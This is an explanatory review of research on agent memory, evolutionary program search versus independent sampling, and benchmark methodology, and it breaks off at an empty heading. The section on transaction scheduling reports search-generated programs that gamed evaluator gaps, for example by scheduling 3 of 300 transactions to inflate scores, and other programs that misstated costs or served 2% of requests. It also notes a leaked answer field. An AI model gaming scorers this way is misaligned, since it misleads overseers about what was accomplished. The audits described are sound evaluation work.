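| Version | MLE-Bench: gpt-oss-120b | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol | KernelBench: gpt-oss-120b | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-sol | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.5 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 1.17× | 1.46× | 2.16× | |
| Folding | +7.9% | +4.2% | +1.6% | +10.3% | +19.2% | +8.3% | +8.6% |
| Deletion | +4.7% | +1.7% | +1.0% | +6.8% | +5.5% | +4.6% | +4.1% |
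| Promotion | +4.4% | +1.0% | +1.2% | +6.0% | +1.4% | +3.7% | +3.0% |
| Merging | +4.5% | +1.2% | +0.9% | +4.3% | +0.7% | +1.4% | +2.2% |
| Compaction | +1.6% | +0.3% | −1.7% | −0.9% | +0.7% | +1.9% | +0.3% |

Folding and compaction each used about 12,100 tokens of context on average, compared with the baseline's 18,400, so saving space doesn't explain folding's advantage. Folding probably does better because it keeps a record of separate attempts, 42 on average.

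The timing of the gains supports this explanation. In the first tenth of a run, when there is little history to lose, about 35% of attempts set a new best score with both folding and the baseline. After that, the rate was 12.0% with folding and 10.2% with the baseline. If folding had helped for an unrelated reason, such as a better prompt, it would probably have helped early in the run too.

The baseline already has a skill library, so the gains from deletion, merging and promotion only show the effect of managing it. To measure the effect of having a library at all, Tam and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent could neither write nor retrieve skills. The baseline did 2.1% better than this version on average. Deletion adds another 4.1%, so a library with deletion does roughly 6% better than no library.

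With gpt-oss-120b, the baseline's unmanaged library had 312 skills at the end of an MLE-Bench run, while the version with deletion had 31. The model has to pick from the library at every attempt, so a shorter list may simply make the useful skills easier to find.

### How much of this could be chance?

Tam and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each version. OpenAI's *mle bench*, the benchmark's official code page, recommends at least three runs.

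A small change in one competition can noticeably affect the average GNS. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an error of 1.096 corresponds to doing nothing and 0.984 to gold. Because this range is narrow and the competition counts double, reducing the error by 0.01 raises the overall average by 1.3 points, nearly as much as Folding's entire gain of 1.5 points with gpt-6-sol.

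One of the ten competitions, Random Acts of Pizza, also has a flaw. Agents must predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, but OpenAI warns that one field in the data reveals the answer and recommends dropping the competition. Tam and colleagues used the data unchanged. An agent that noticed the field could go from a bronze-level score to a perfect one, which would raise its overall average by 4.6 points. The averages do not show whether any agent did.

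The consistency of the results is more convincing than the size of any one gain. The same version came first in all six settings, which would happen only about once in 7,800 studies if all six versions were equally good. The three skill-management variants also beat the baseline in every setting. These 18 comparisons are not independent, because a single unlucky baseline run would make all three variants look good. But if the variants and the baseline were equally good, the baseline would come last of the four in all six settings only about once in 4,100 studies.

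The ranking of the three variants is much less certain. Deletion beat promotion in five of six settings, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time.

### Why the gains shrink with stronger models

On MLE-Bench, folding improved the score by 7.9% with gpt-oss-120b, 4.2% with gpt-6-luna and 1.6% with gpt-6-sol. One might conclude that better models need less help from their memory. But better models also start closer to the gold standard, which leaves less room for improvement:

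| Model | Baseline's distance to gold | Folding's gain | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.5 points | 5.6 points | 19% |
| gpt-6-luna | 13.9 points | 3.6 points | 26% |
| gpt-6-sol | 6.8 points | 1.5 points | 22% |

Measured this way, folding helped all three models about equally. An agent can beat the gold threshold, so the ceiling is not absolute, but going much beyond the best human teams is hard and in some competitions impossible. In one of the ten competitions, gold already requires a score of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

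On KernelBench, which has no such reference point, the gains did not shrink steadily. Folding helped gpt-6-luna most, and gpt-6-sol still gained 8.3%. The smaller gains on MLE-Bench are therefore weak evidence that stronger models benefit less from their history.

The gpt-oss-120b agent picked six or seven skills per attempt, gpt-6-luna one or two, and gpt-6-sol only about one every two attempts. Tam and colleagues suggest that this is one reason skill management helped gpt-oss-120b most. Deletion still improved gpt-6-sol's kernels by 4.6%, which is somewhat surprising given how few skills it used.

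### MLEvolver: three more medals, almost the same score

The researchers then combined folding and deletion in a harness called MLEvolver. They compared it with AIDE, which searches a tree of candidate programs, and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. All three used gpt-6-sol, a 32,000-token context and 100 attempts per task. The tasks were the 22 competitions of MLE-Bench Lite, the benchmark's easiest group, and the 50 KernelBench problems on complete model architectures. Some figures in the table were calculated from the study's percentages.

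| Measure | MLEvolver | AIDE | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions with any medal | 16 of 22 | 13 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Gold medals | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average GNS | 98.1 | 96.7 | 95.6 |
| Kernels faster than PyTorch | 47 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Average speedup | 2.99× | 1.85× | 1.41× |

MLEvolver won 23% more medals than AIDE, but its GNS was only 1.4% higher. AIDE also had a higher GNS than OpenEvolve despite winning fewer medals.

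The reason is that medals depend on a threshold. *MLZero* (2025) lists the thresholds for several MLE-Bench competitions. The next table converts four of them into GNS, taking the chance score as 0.5:

| Competition | GNS of the median human team | GNS needed for bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial Cactus Identification | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Jigsaw Toxic Comments | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| MLSP 2013 Birds | 84.0 | 85.8 |
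| Random Acts of Pizza | 20.8 | 40.1 |

On the toxic-comments task, bronze requires a score of 0.9864. If one agent scores 0.9863 and another 0.9865, only the second wins a medal, although their GNS differs by 0.04 points. Three results like that would raise the medal count from 13 to 16 with almost no change in average GNS. On the pizza task, an agent could improve its GNS by 50 points after reaching bronze and still have only one medal.

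GNS, by contrast, can make important differences look small. On the toxic-comments task, only 1.4 points separate the median human team from a gold medal. MLEvolver's average lead over AIDE is also 1.4 points, which could represent a lot of progress or very little, depending on which competitions it came from.

A third option is the percentage of human teams that an agent beats. *MLE-World* (2026) uses this percentile as its main measure because agents never won gold on 12 of its 17 tasks and never won any medal on nine. In the cactus competition, 150 teams had a perfect score, so a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal despite being at the 87.7th percentile. Using percentiles instead of medals can reverse a ranking. In a comparison by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, CobraAgent won medals in 78.9% of runs with an average percentile of 72.7, while their own agent, AIRA2, won medals in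 72.2% with an average percentile of 81.5. One drawback of percentiles is that a tiny improvement can overtake hundreds of teams on a crowded leaderboard.

Three extra medals are weak evidence that MLEvolver is better than AIDE. If MLEvolver won medals in all 13 competitions where AIDE did, plus three more, the two would differ on only three competitions. Two equally good agents would differ this way, with the same agent winning all three, a quarter of the time. The lead on KernelBench is much more convincing because there is a large difference in both the number of faster kernels and the average speedup.

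The cause of MLEvolver's lead is also unclear, because the three harnesses differ in more than their memories and the researchers did not run their own baseline on all 22 competitions. They had already used six of the 22 to choose folding and deletion, so the test was not entirely on held-out tasks.

### The score that guides the agent is also the reported score

MLE-Bench normally gives agents no feedback from the test set. In the original setup (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024, *MLE-bench*), an agent can check whether its submission file has the right format, but it can't see its score. It has to estimate how good its solutions are from the training data and decide which one to submit.

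Tam and colleagues' agents get the benchmark's own score after each of their 100 attempts, and only the best score counts. Unlike an agent that makes a single blind submission, they never lose a medal by choosing the wrong solution, and they can use the test scores to decide what to try next.

Several studies have measured the value of the first advantage. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found that choosing the final solution by its test score would raise medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. On 22 competitions, that is two or three medals, about the gap between MLEvolver and AIDE. The effect depends on the agent. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, report that an agent that made independent attempts lost 6.8 percentile points to imperfect selection, while one that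 worked in a single long session lost 1.9.

Some of the benefit of choosing by test score is luck. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at a task with 64 test cases, and each attempt has a true accuracy of 80%. The measured accuracy of each attempt has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent across attempts, the highest-scoring attempt would typically score about 92%. In practice, one agent's attempts tend to fail on the same cases, so the effect is smaller. Two of the ten competitions in the memory comparison have test sets this small, one with 64 bird recordings and the other with 29 scanned documents.

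The value of the second advantage is harder to estimate. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) formally describes how, after an agent has repeatedly adjusted its model in response to scores from one dataset, the gap between the model's score there and its true performance can in principle be large. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found little sign of this in practice. They let their agents see scores from one hidden dataset and kept another for the final choice. Choosing by either gave nearly the same test results, even after 72 hours. They attribute most of the decline seen in earlier studies to unreliable scoring by the agents themselves.

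All six memory versions received the same feedback, so comparing them with each other is fairer than comparing them with an outside leaderboard. But folding preserves the scores of many more attempts, which could also help the agent overfit to the test set. The researchers could check this by guiding the agent with one dataset and grading it once on another. This overfitting can't explain folding's gains on KernelBench, where speed is the goal and the correctness tests use random inputs.

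In the comparison of whole systems, AIDE and MLEvolver may not even have received the same feedback. AIDE normally chooses which program to improve by testing programs on held-back parts of the training data. Tam and colleagues do not say whether they replaced this with the test scores that MLEvolver received.

MLEvolver's 72.7% is therefore not comparable with the figures on OpenAI's leaderboard. In Chan and colleagues' tests, extra graded attempts roughly doubled the medal rate of AIDE with o1-preview, from 16.9% for one run to 34.1% for the best of eight. The leaderboard lists 80.3% on the same 22 competitions for MLEvolve, a different system with a similar name (*MLEvolve*, 2026). MLEvolve used another model and had 12 hours per task instead of 100 attempts, so the two percentages do not show which harness is better.

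### Longer contexts and coding agents

The 32,000-token limit makes memory management especially important, but current models can read far more. When Tam and colleagues gave MLEvolver 128,000 tokens with gpt-6-luna, it won one more medal on MLE-Bench Lite and beat PyTorch on three more KernelBench problems. They did not test the baseline with the longer context, which would have let it keep at least four times as many full attempts and might have reduced folding's advantage.

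Their agent also writes each program in one go, without being able to look at the data or test parts of the code first. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do both, but the study leaves them out because it is hard to define what counts as one attempt for them. Brilliantov and colleagues found that being able to inspect data and test code made by far the largest difference on MLE-Bench. For every leading model they tested, a plain coding agent matched or beat four more elaborate harnesses, including MLEvolve, when all of them used that model with the same hardware and time limit.

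They also compared coding agents that built on their earlier solutions with one that started afresh each time. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6). In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' ablation, agents that could build on earlier solutions led by 7.8 points after 24 hours, but with a standard error of about 5 points. Both results are compatible with a modest benefit from keeping a history. Neither experiment tested folding, so it remains unknown whether folding would add anything for a coding agent with a long context.

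## Evolutionary program search compared with independent sampling

Each request to the model costs more when an agent builds on its earlier programs, because the request has to include some of the old code. The same money could buy more programs written from scratch. Evolutionary program search suits a comparison of the two approaches because its tasks are scored automatically and researchers have logged more than a hundred thousand attempts.

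*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Given the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, evolution led by 23–28%.

### The search loop

A typical task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which checks the circles and adds up their radii. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

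1. The system picks a "parent" program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
5. The new program goes into the database, where it can become a parent itself.

The programs often search for a solution rather than contain one. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and score it by the best object it finds. This way, one slow call to a language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates.

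AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat it on about 20%. In circle packing, it raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586. OpenEvolve follows the same loop, with several separate populations of programs. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is designed to need fewer programs. It favours parents with high scores and few offspring, rejects near-copies of existing code, and shifts work towards whichever language model has produced the largest improvements. It beat AlphaEvolve's packing after 150 programs.

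These records don't show that evolution was necessary, because the best result improves with more attempts, as pass@k does, even if the model learns nothing from earlier ones. Independent sampling is therefore the natural control. It uses the same model, task and evaluator but doesn't show the model its earlier attempts.

Lange and colleagues included a similar control that always edited the starting program, and it did worse than the versions that chose parents by score. But Oved and colleagues point out that such controls usually generate only as many programs as the full system, even though the controls cost much less to run.

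### Nine problems at 20 dollars each

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three methods had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models with the same short prompts.

The first baseline is independent sampling. In the second, sequential conditioned sampling, the model writes 20 programs, is given three that ran successfully, chosen at random, and writes 20 more. After ten such generations, the process restarts from scratch. This method uses earlier programs without selecting the good ones.

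Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. Both counts include two ties:

| Result against ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Independent sampling thus did worse on five of the seven problems that didn't end in a tie. Two equally good methods would split seven problems at least that unevenly 45% of the time, so this is weak evidence that either method is better. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a lucky or unlucky run could change the count.

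Sequential conditioned sampling, which uses earlier attempts, had the stronger result. This suggests that ShinkaEvolve's elaborate rules for choosing parents add little, though the history of earlier attempts may still be useful.

In ten machine-learning competitions from MLE-Bench, where each method had 24 hours, sequential conditioned sampling beat the tree-search agent AIDE in six, while independent sampling beat it in only two. Even independent sampling involved some feedback in these competitions, because programs written in one go almost never ran and the researchers let the model debug each one. In ten programming contests with 50 programs per method, both sampling baselines beat ShinkaEvolve in eight.

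### Hints in the prompt and the choice of search space

A comparison of search methods can mislead if one method gets better instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve found its published packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still be split this way a fifth of the time, so this test alone is weak evidence that the prompt matters.

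In a more striking example from Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve at first failed to match the best known construction in a problem about small sets of points with a certain geometric property. The researchers then added to the prompt how small a set was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately began finding better sets and eventually matched the known size.

Hints don't help every method equally. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to their baselines, the score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and the score for sequential conditioned sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect that the prompt's hints were written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. Giving every method the same prompt is fairer than using different ones, but a prompt developed for one method can still give it an advantage.

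The definition of the problem can matter more than the prompt or the search method. In one of the nine problems, the "uncertainty inequality", the programs look for a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all searched among functions built from four terms, and all reached 0.3521, slightly better than the best human result of 0.3523.

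Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rewrote the formula to avoid numerical errors. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and it came from changes people made before the search began.

When several methods reach exactly the same result, the search space probably limited that result. The tie is therefore little evidence of how the methods would compare on a problem with more room for improvement.

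### Agent designs picked by luck

Search methods can also design agents. Each candidate is then a program that calls a language model several times to answer a question, for example by asking for several solutions and a critique. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on AIME, a mathematics competition. Each candidate answered the 30 questions from 2024 three times, and the search kept the one with the highest accuracy.

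All the winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The 2025 questions are probably harder, but a simple majority vote over repeated answers lost only about five points. The winners' scores on the 2024 questions also fell when the researchers repeated the original test ten times. ShinkaEvolve's design was no better than the one from independent sampling, and both did worse than the majority vote.

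The cause is selecting the highest of many noisy scores, as with the best of 100 attempts on MLE-Bench. The researchers estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a design's measured accuracy to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of the 2025 questions. This implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points with three repetitions. If 50 designs were equally good, the highest measured score would typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above their true accuracy, or about five points with three repetitions.

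The proposed remedy is to give every design a limited test, then retest the top 20% more thoroughly. This uses about half the resources of testing every design thoroughly. With this method, independent sampling found a design that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

### What one proposal costs

Oved and colleagues compared evolutionary search with independent sampling, using 600 logged evolutionary runs. They tested OpenEvolve and two newer methods: EvoX, which also revises its rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during the run. Each method ran 40 times on each of five tasks and produced 200 candidate programs per run. The model was gpt-5-mini. For the control, they independently sampled 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone.

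A proposal used 23,000 tokens on average with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 33,900 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, depending on the task. Averaged over the five tasks, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. A proposal's prompt contains the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run, and some proposals require more than one call to the model.

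Suppose an evolutionary proposal uses 28,000 tokens and an independent sample uses 4,900. If each method is allowed a thousand programs, evolutionary search uses 28 million tokens and sampling uses 4.9 million, less than a fifth as many. With the full 28 million, sampling would get about 5,700 attempts.

The value of the extra attempts depends on how rare a good program is. If one sample in a thousand reaches a given score, the chance of getting at least one rises from 63% with 1,000 samples to 99.7% with 5,700. If only one in a million does, the same increase in samples raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.6%.

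The next table shows evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score, so 1.00 means a tie. The ranges cover the three evolutionary methods, after the researchers removed invalid programs.

| Task | Cost of a proposal in samples | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 6.0 | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between cloud regions) | 5.8 | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
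| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (assigning work to model servers) | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Comparing the methods at equal tokens instead of equal proposals reduced evolution's advantage only slightly, although Oved and colleagues conclude that this advantage is often an accounting artifact. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs at equal proposals and in 12 at equal tokens, and the average ratio fell from 1.09 to 1.07. Six times as many attempts did not help sampling much because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the number of samples did not raise its score in circle packing and raised it by at most 3.6% elsewhere.

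Small percentage differences can still be important. In circle packing, AlphaEvolve drew attention for improving on the previous record by 0.07%. If evolution reaches 2.63 and leads by 4%, sampling reaches only about 2.53, well below what people had already achieved. A 4% saving on data transfers may also matter more or less than a 4% better packing, so the average percentage over tasks has no clear meaning.

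Most of the differences are too consistent to be due to chance. In 14 of the 15 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the equal-token ratio lay above 1, though only barely for PRISM. The exception was OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, where the interval ran from 0.97 to 1.12.

### Which budget to match

Evolutionary methods also differ from one another in how much compute they use. On Heilbronn, an AdaEvolve proposal used 1.9 times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal, so comparing the two at an equal number of proposals gives AdaEvolve almost twice the compute. Matching the number of model calls instead does little to correct this, because calls late in a run have longer prompts.

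Tokens are a better measure of the model's work, but they don't convert directly to dollars. Providers usually charge less for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes, and evolution uses a larger share of its tokens to read old programs. At equal dollar cost, sampling would therefore probably get fewer than 5.7 attempts per proposal.

Cost in dollars can also be used to compare models. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on a fairly easy problem with two models, one of which cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall. On a harder problem, the cheaper model did not find the most elaborate constructions.

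Testing the programs is sometimes the main expense. Novikov and colleagues allow for evaluations that each take around 100 hours of computing. Testing 5,700 samples instead of 1,000 proposals would then be prohibitively expensive, and it would be fairer to compare the methods using the same number of proposals. Testing was also a major expense for the AIME agent designs. Each design costs $1 to $10 in model calls to test, so Gideoni and colleagues limited the number they tested.

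### The schedule with three transactions

Before the researchers checked the programs, the largest advantage for evolution was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent sample. The task is to order 300 database transactions, in three workloads of 100, so that they finish as quickly as possible. The score is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1+\text{makespan}},$$

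where the makespan is the total time the schedule takes. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227, for a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277. It had scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297.

The evaluator checked that the transactions in the schedule were in a valid order, but not that all of them were included. Oved and colleagues therefore went through each run in order, re-executing a program and counting its transactions only if it would have become the best valid program so far. This took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the independent samples.

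The audit reduced AdaEvolve's ratio from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02, because its best program had also left out about 45 transactions. Comparing the methods at equal tokens would not have revealed the problem, because AdaEvolve found the exploit early, using few tokens. Its ratio was 5.06 whether the comparison used equal proposals or equal tokens.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a flaw can change a ranking. It disclosed the exploit but kept every program that the official evaluator accepted, so that its scores would be comparable with previous work. AdaEvolve ranked first, OpenEvolve second and EvoX last, although EvoX's best program was the only one of the three that completed the whole task.

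### Why taking the maximum spreads scorer errors

Program search reports the best score it finds, so a rare error can determine the result even if it hardly affects the average. If one program in a thousand exploits a flaw and scores 21,277 while all the others score 4,200, the average rises by only 0.4%, too little to notice. But there is a 99.97% chance that the best of 8,000 programs exploits the flaw.

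Longer and wider searches make this worse. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the three-transaction program. A researcher who did a single run would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, but keeping the best of all 40 made it certain.

Independent sampling can select a program that exploits the scoring too, because it also keeps the best program. Evolution can also spread the exploit, because high-scoring programs become parents. In the worst run on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the exploit and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as the exploit, so the search was no longer optimizing for the real task.

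Two other evaluators had gaps. The Cloudcast evaluator accepted plans that misstated the price of sending data, and removing one such plan lowered EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to 1.05. In PRISM, the best program in 22 of 120 runs served only 2% of the requests, but the logs recorded this, so the researchers could exclude those programs without rerunning them. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn check the whole solution, and the audit found no exploits in either.

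Georgiev and colleagues encountered the same problem in AlphaEvolve. For example, if an evaluator checks only selected points to test whether a function is positive, a program can find a function that is negative between them. Storing a simple measure of completeness for each candidate, such as the number of transactions scheduled, would make most audits much easier.

### When earlier programs help

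The Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution still led independent sampling by at least 23% on this task when both used the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues attribute the lead to a long series of possible improvements, which lets repeated edits to a good program keep improving it.

The comparison may also have ended too early to show evolution's full advantage. It covered only 28 to 48 million tokens per task because the 8,000 independent samples used no more than that. Evolution's scores were still rising at that point, and the comparison included only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. The researchers therefore regard their margins as lower bounds, which is reasonable for tasks on which sampling had stopped improving but less clearly so for Cloudcast.

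Evolution's advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17–26% on Heilbronn and 1–7% in circle packing, similar to the results with gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did much better on the other three tasks, where its average ratio at equal tokens was 1.30, compared with 1.02 for gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, its lead grew from at most 5% with gpt-5-mini to 53–59% with Gemini. None of the three models is among the strongest available, so it is still unknown how much evolution would help a leading model.

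A much simpler procedure may provide most of the benefit of evolutionary search. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) keep only the best program so far and ask the model for many edits to it. An edit that scores at least as high replaces the old program. The control makes the same number of requests but always edits the original program.

Hill Sampling beat this control in circle packing and reached the best score on a problem posed by Paul Erdős. On a problem about sets of integers, there was no significant difference. The starting program for that problem searched only integers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger ones, so most edits probably explored the wrong range. Hill Sampling and the control both edit an existing program, so their prompts are closer in length than those of evolution and independent sampling, and matching the number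 of requests is less of a problem.

Beck and colleagues also tried adding features such as archives of several good programs, rules to preserve diversity and separate populations on the Erdős problem. None helped significantly, but with only three runs per method, they could have missed a modest gain.

Lange and colleagues had found the opposite in ShinkaEvolve. Always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing gains, and their weighted choice of parents did better. The disagreement may be due to the difference in budgets, since ShinkaEvolve set its circle-packing record with 150 programs and Hill Sampling used about 7,000. With that many attempts, a search may escape a dead end by luck, without rules designed to prevent one.

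Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, comparing 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, with more than 3.1 million generated programs. Their baseline also always edited the best program so far. No procedure was reliably best across the combinations, and full versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler ones. Tree search, which can return to a less promising program and develop it further, helped on some combinations, especially on Heilbronn.

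The study didn't test independent sampling, so it can't show whether history helps at all. It suggests that a developer should try several procedures on a new problem. Early progress predicted the final score, and Gupta and colleagues got better results when they started several procedures, stopped the weak runs and gave their budget to the others than when they picked one procedure at random.

Evolution and independent sampling can also be combined by starting several evolutionary runs and keeping the best. The best number of runs varies. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst of the three methods with one run and the best with 40. The best method in a single-run comparison may therefore not be the best for someone who can do more runs.

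### How evolutionary runs spend their budget

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. Each run had 100 iterations.

Few of the iterations led to the final program. The best program was typically six steps from the starting program in the mathematical tasks and four in the programming tasks. Most other attempts were on branches the search abandoned. These attempts were not all wasted, since nobody can know in advance which branch will succeed, and independent sampling also discards every program but one.

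In a typical run, about 30% of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. Some of these repeated lines may be harmless, such as a common loop header, but the pattern suggests that the models often undo and redo the same change. A prompt that lists recent deletions might prevent some of this repetition.

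Much of the remaining effort went into tuning numeric settings, such as a step size or the number of restarts, which was the most common kind of edit. Switching to a different algorithm or adding a software library was less common but more likely to raise the score.

Ordinary optimisation software can tune the numbers in a program without a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems, had a model identify the adjustable numbers once, and let an optimiser try 24 combinations of values. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best result of the full run. On one Heilbronn problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the same run gave 0.886.

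The experiment shows that many of the later iterations were an inefficient way to adjust a few numbers. The early iterations may still have been necessary, because the tuned programs were products of evolution. Nobody has yet tuned the best independent samples in the same way. Doing so would show how much of evolution's lead on Heilbronn comes from better algorithms and how much from better settings.

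## PAST-Bench: the same agent with memory on and off

Independent sampling is a natural control for an agent that works on a single problem. If an agent carries memory from one task to the next, the control should be the same agent on the same later tasks, without access to what it stored earlier. EvoScientist's before-and-after test may not have used such a control.

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests the same agent with memory on and off. Its tasks are personal-assistant work, such as sharing meeting notes and sorting support tickets, so its scores are poor evidence of how much memory helps in scientific research. But the design works for any agent with a memory, including the scientific agents in benchmarks such as RecurSciBench and ScienceClaw-Eval.

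### Episodes and the self-evolution gap

PAST-Bench has 204 tasks, called episodes, in 26 families. The episodes in a family all depend on the same information, such as a user's preference or a procedure for handling incidents. Each episode starts a new session without the earlier conversation, so the agent can carry information into later episodes only by storing it. Xue and colleagues call access to this stored material "persistence".

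In a first-contact episode, the agent can't yet have stored anything useful. Learning episodes then supply useful information, and in some families an update episode corrects it. Evaluation episodes set new tasks that require this information but don't repeat it.

Subtracting the first-contact score from the evaluation score does not reliably measure the benefit of memory, because the two scores come from different tasks. If an agent scores 0.4 on first contact and 0.6 later, the later tasks may have been easier. If they were harder, the score might not rise even if memory helped. Xue and colleagues therefore use first-contact scores only to see how much room there is for improvement.

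To measure the effect of memory, they run every evaluation episode with persistence on and with persistence off. The prompt, tools, grader and random seed stay the same. The self-evolution gap for a family *f* is

$$\Delta_f = S_f^{\text{on}} - S_f^{\text{off}},$$

where *S* is the average score on the family's evaluation episodes. The researchers average the gaps within each of four capabilities, then across the capabilities.

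Scores run from 0 to 1. Completing the task counts for 80% of the score and recovering from tool errors for 20%, but a safety violation reduces the whole score to zero. An agent that makes no tool errors gets the full 0.2 for recovery, even if it completes nothing. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the agent completed less than 40% of the task.

### One family: a date that changed

In the "fact correction" family, an earlier note moves a release freeze (the date after which nobody may change a piece of software) from 14 June to 16 June 2026. In an evaluation episode, the agent must read a new note, list the action items, give the current freeze date and share the note with the right people. The new note does not contain the freeze date.

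Xue and colleagues tested Hermes, an open-source agent framework, with MiniMax-M2.7 as its backbone model. In one published run, Hermes listed the action items but said the note gave no date, and told the user to ask the owners. The researchers also built an extended version, Hermes+, which stores each fact's current and previous values but shows the model only the current one. Hermes+ gave the correct date.

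Persistence was on in both of these runs, so they don't show what it contributed. The scores for the whole family do:

| Agent | Persistence off | Persistence on | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| Hermes+ | 0.47 | 0.97 | +0.49 |

Hermes had access to its memory but gained nothing from it. Both agents could earn points for the action items and for sharing the note even if they didn't know the date, which is probably why the scores without persistence are around half.

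### What the control episodes rule out

A positive gap can have causes other than the agent learning the intended lesson, so each family also has control episodes that test other explanations. The examples in the last column are invented and use the freeze date.

| Other explanation | What the control episode does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the prompt | removes the earlier information | If the agent still answers "16 June", the prompt gives the date away. |
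| Surface memorisation | adds irrelevant or similar-looking information | An agent that only matches the word "freeze" gives another project's date. |
| Stale reuse | presents an obsolete memory | An agent that repeats any stored date answers "14 June". |
| Wrong mechanism | presents an incorrect skill or the wrong source | An agent that follows any saved procedure takes the date from an unrelated calendar. |

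Xue and colleagues count a gap as evidence of self-evolution only if it is larger than these explanations could account for. The gaps in their main results are the differences between the scores with memory on and off, with nothing subtracted for the controls.

### Gains from persistence

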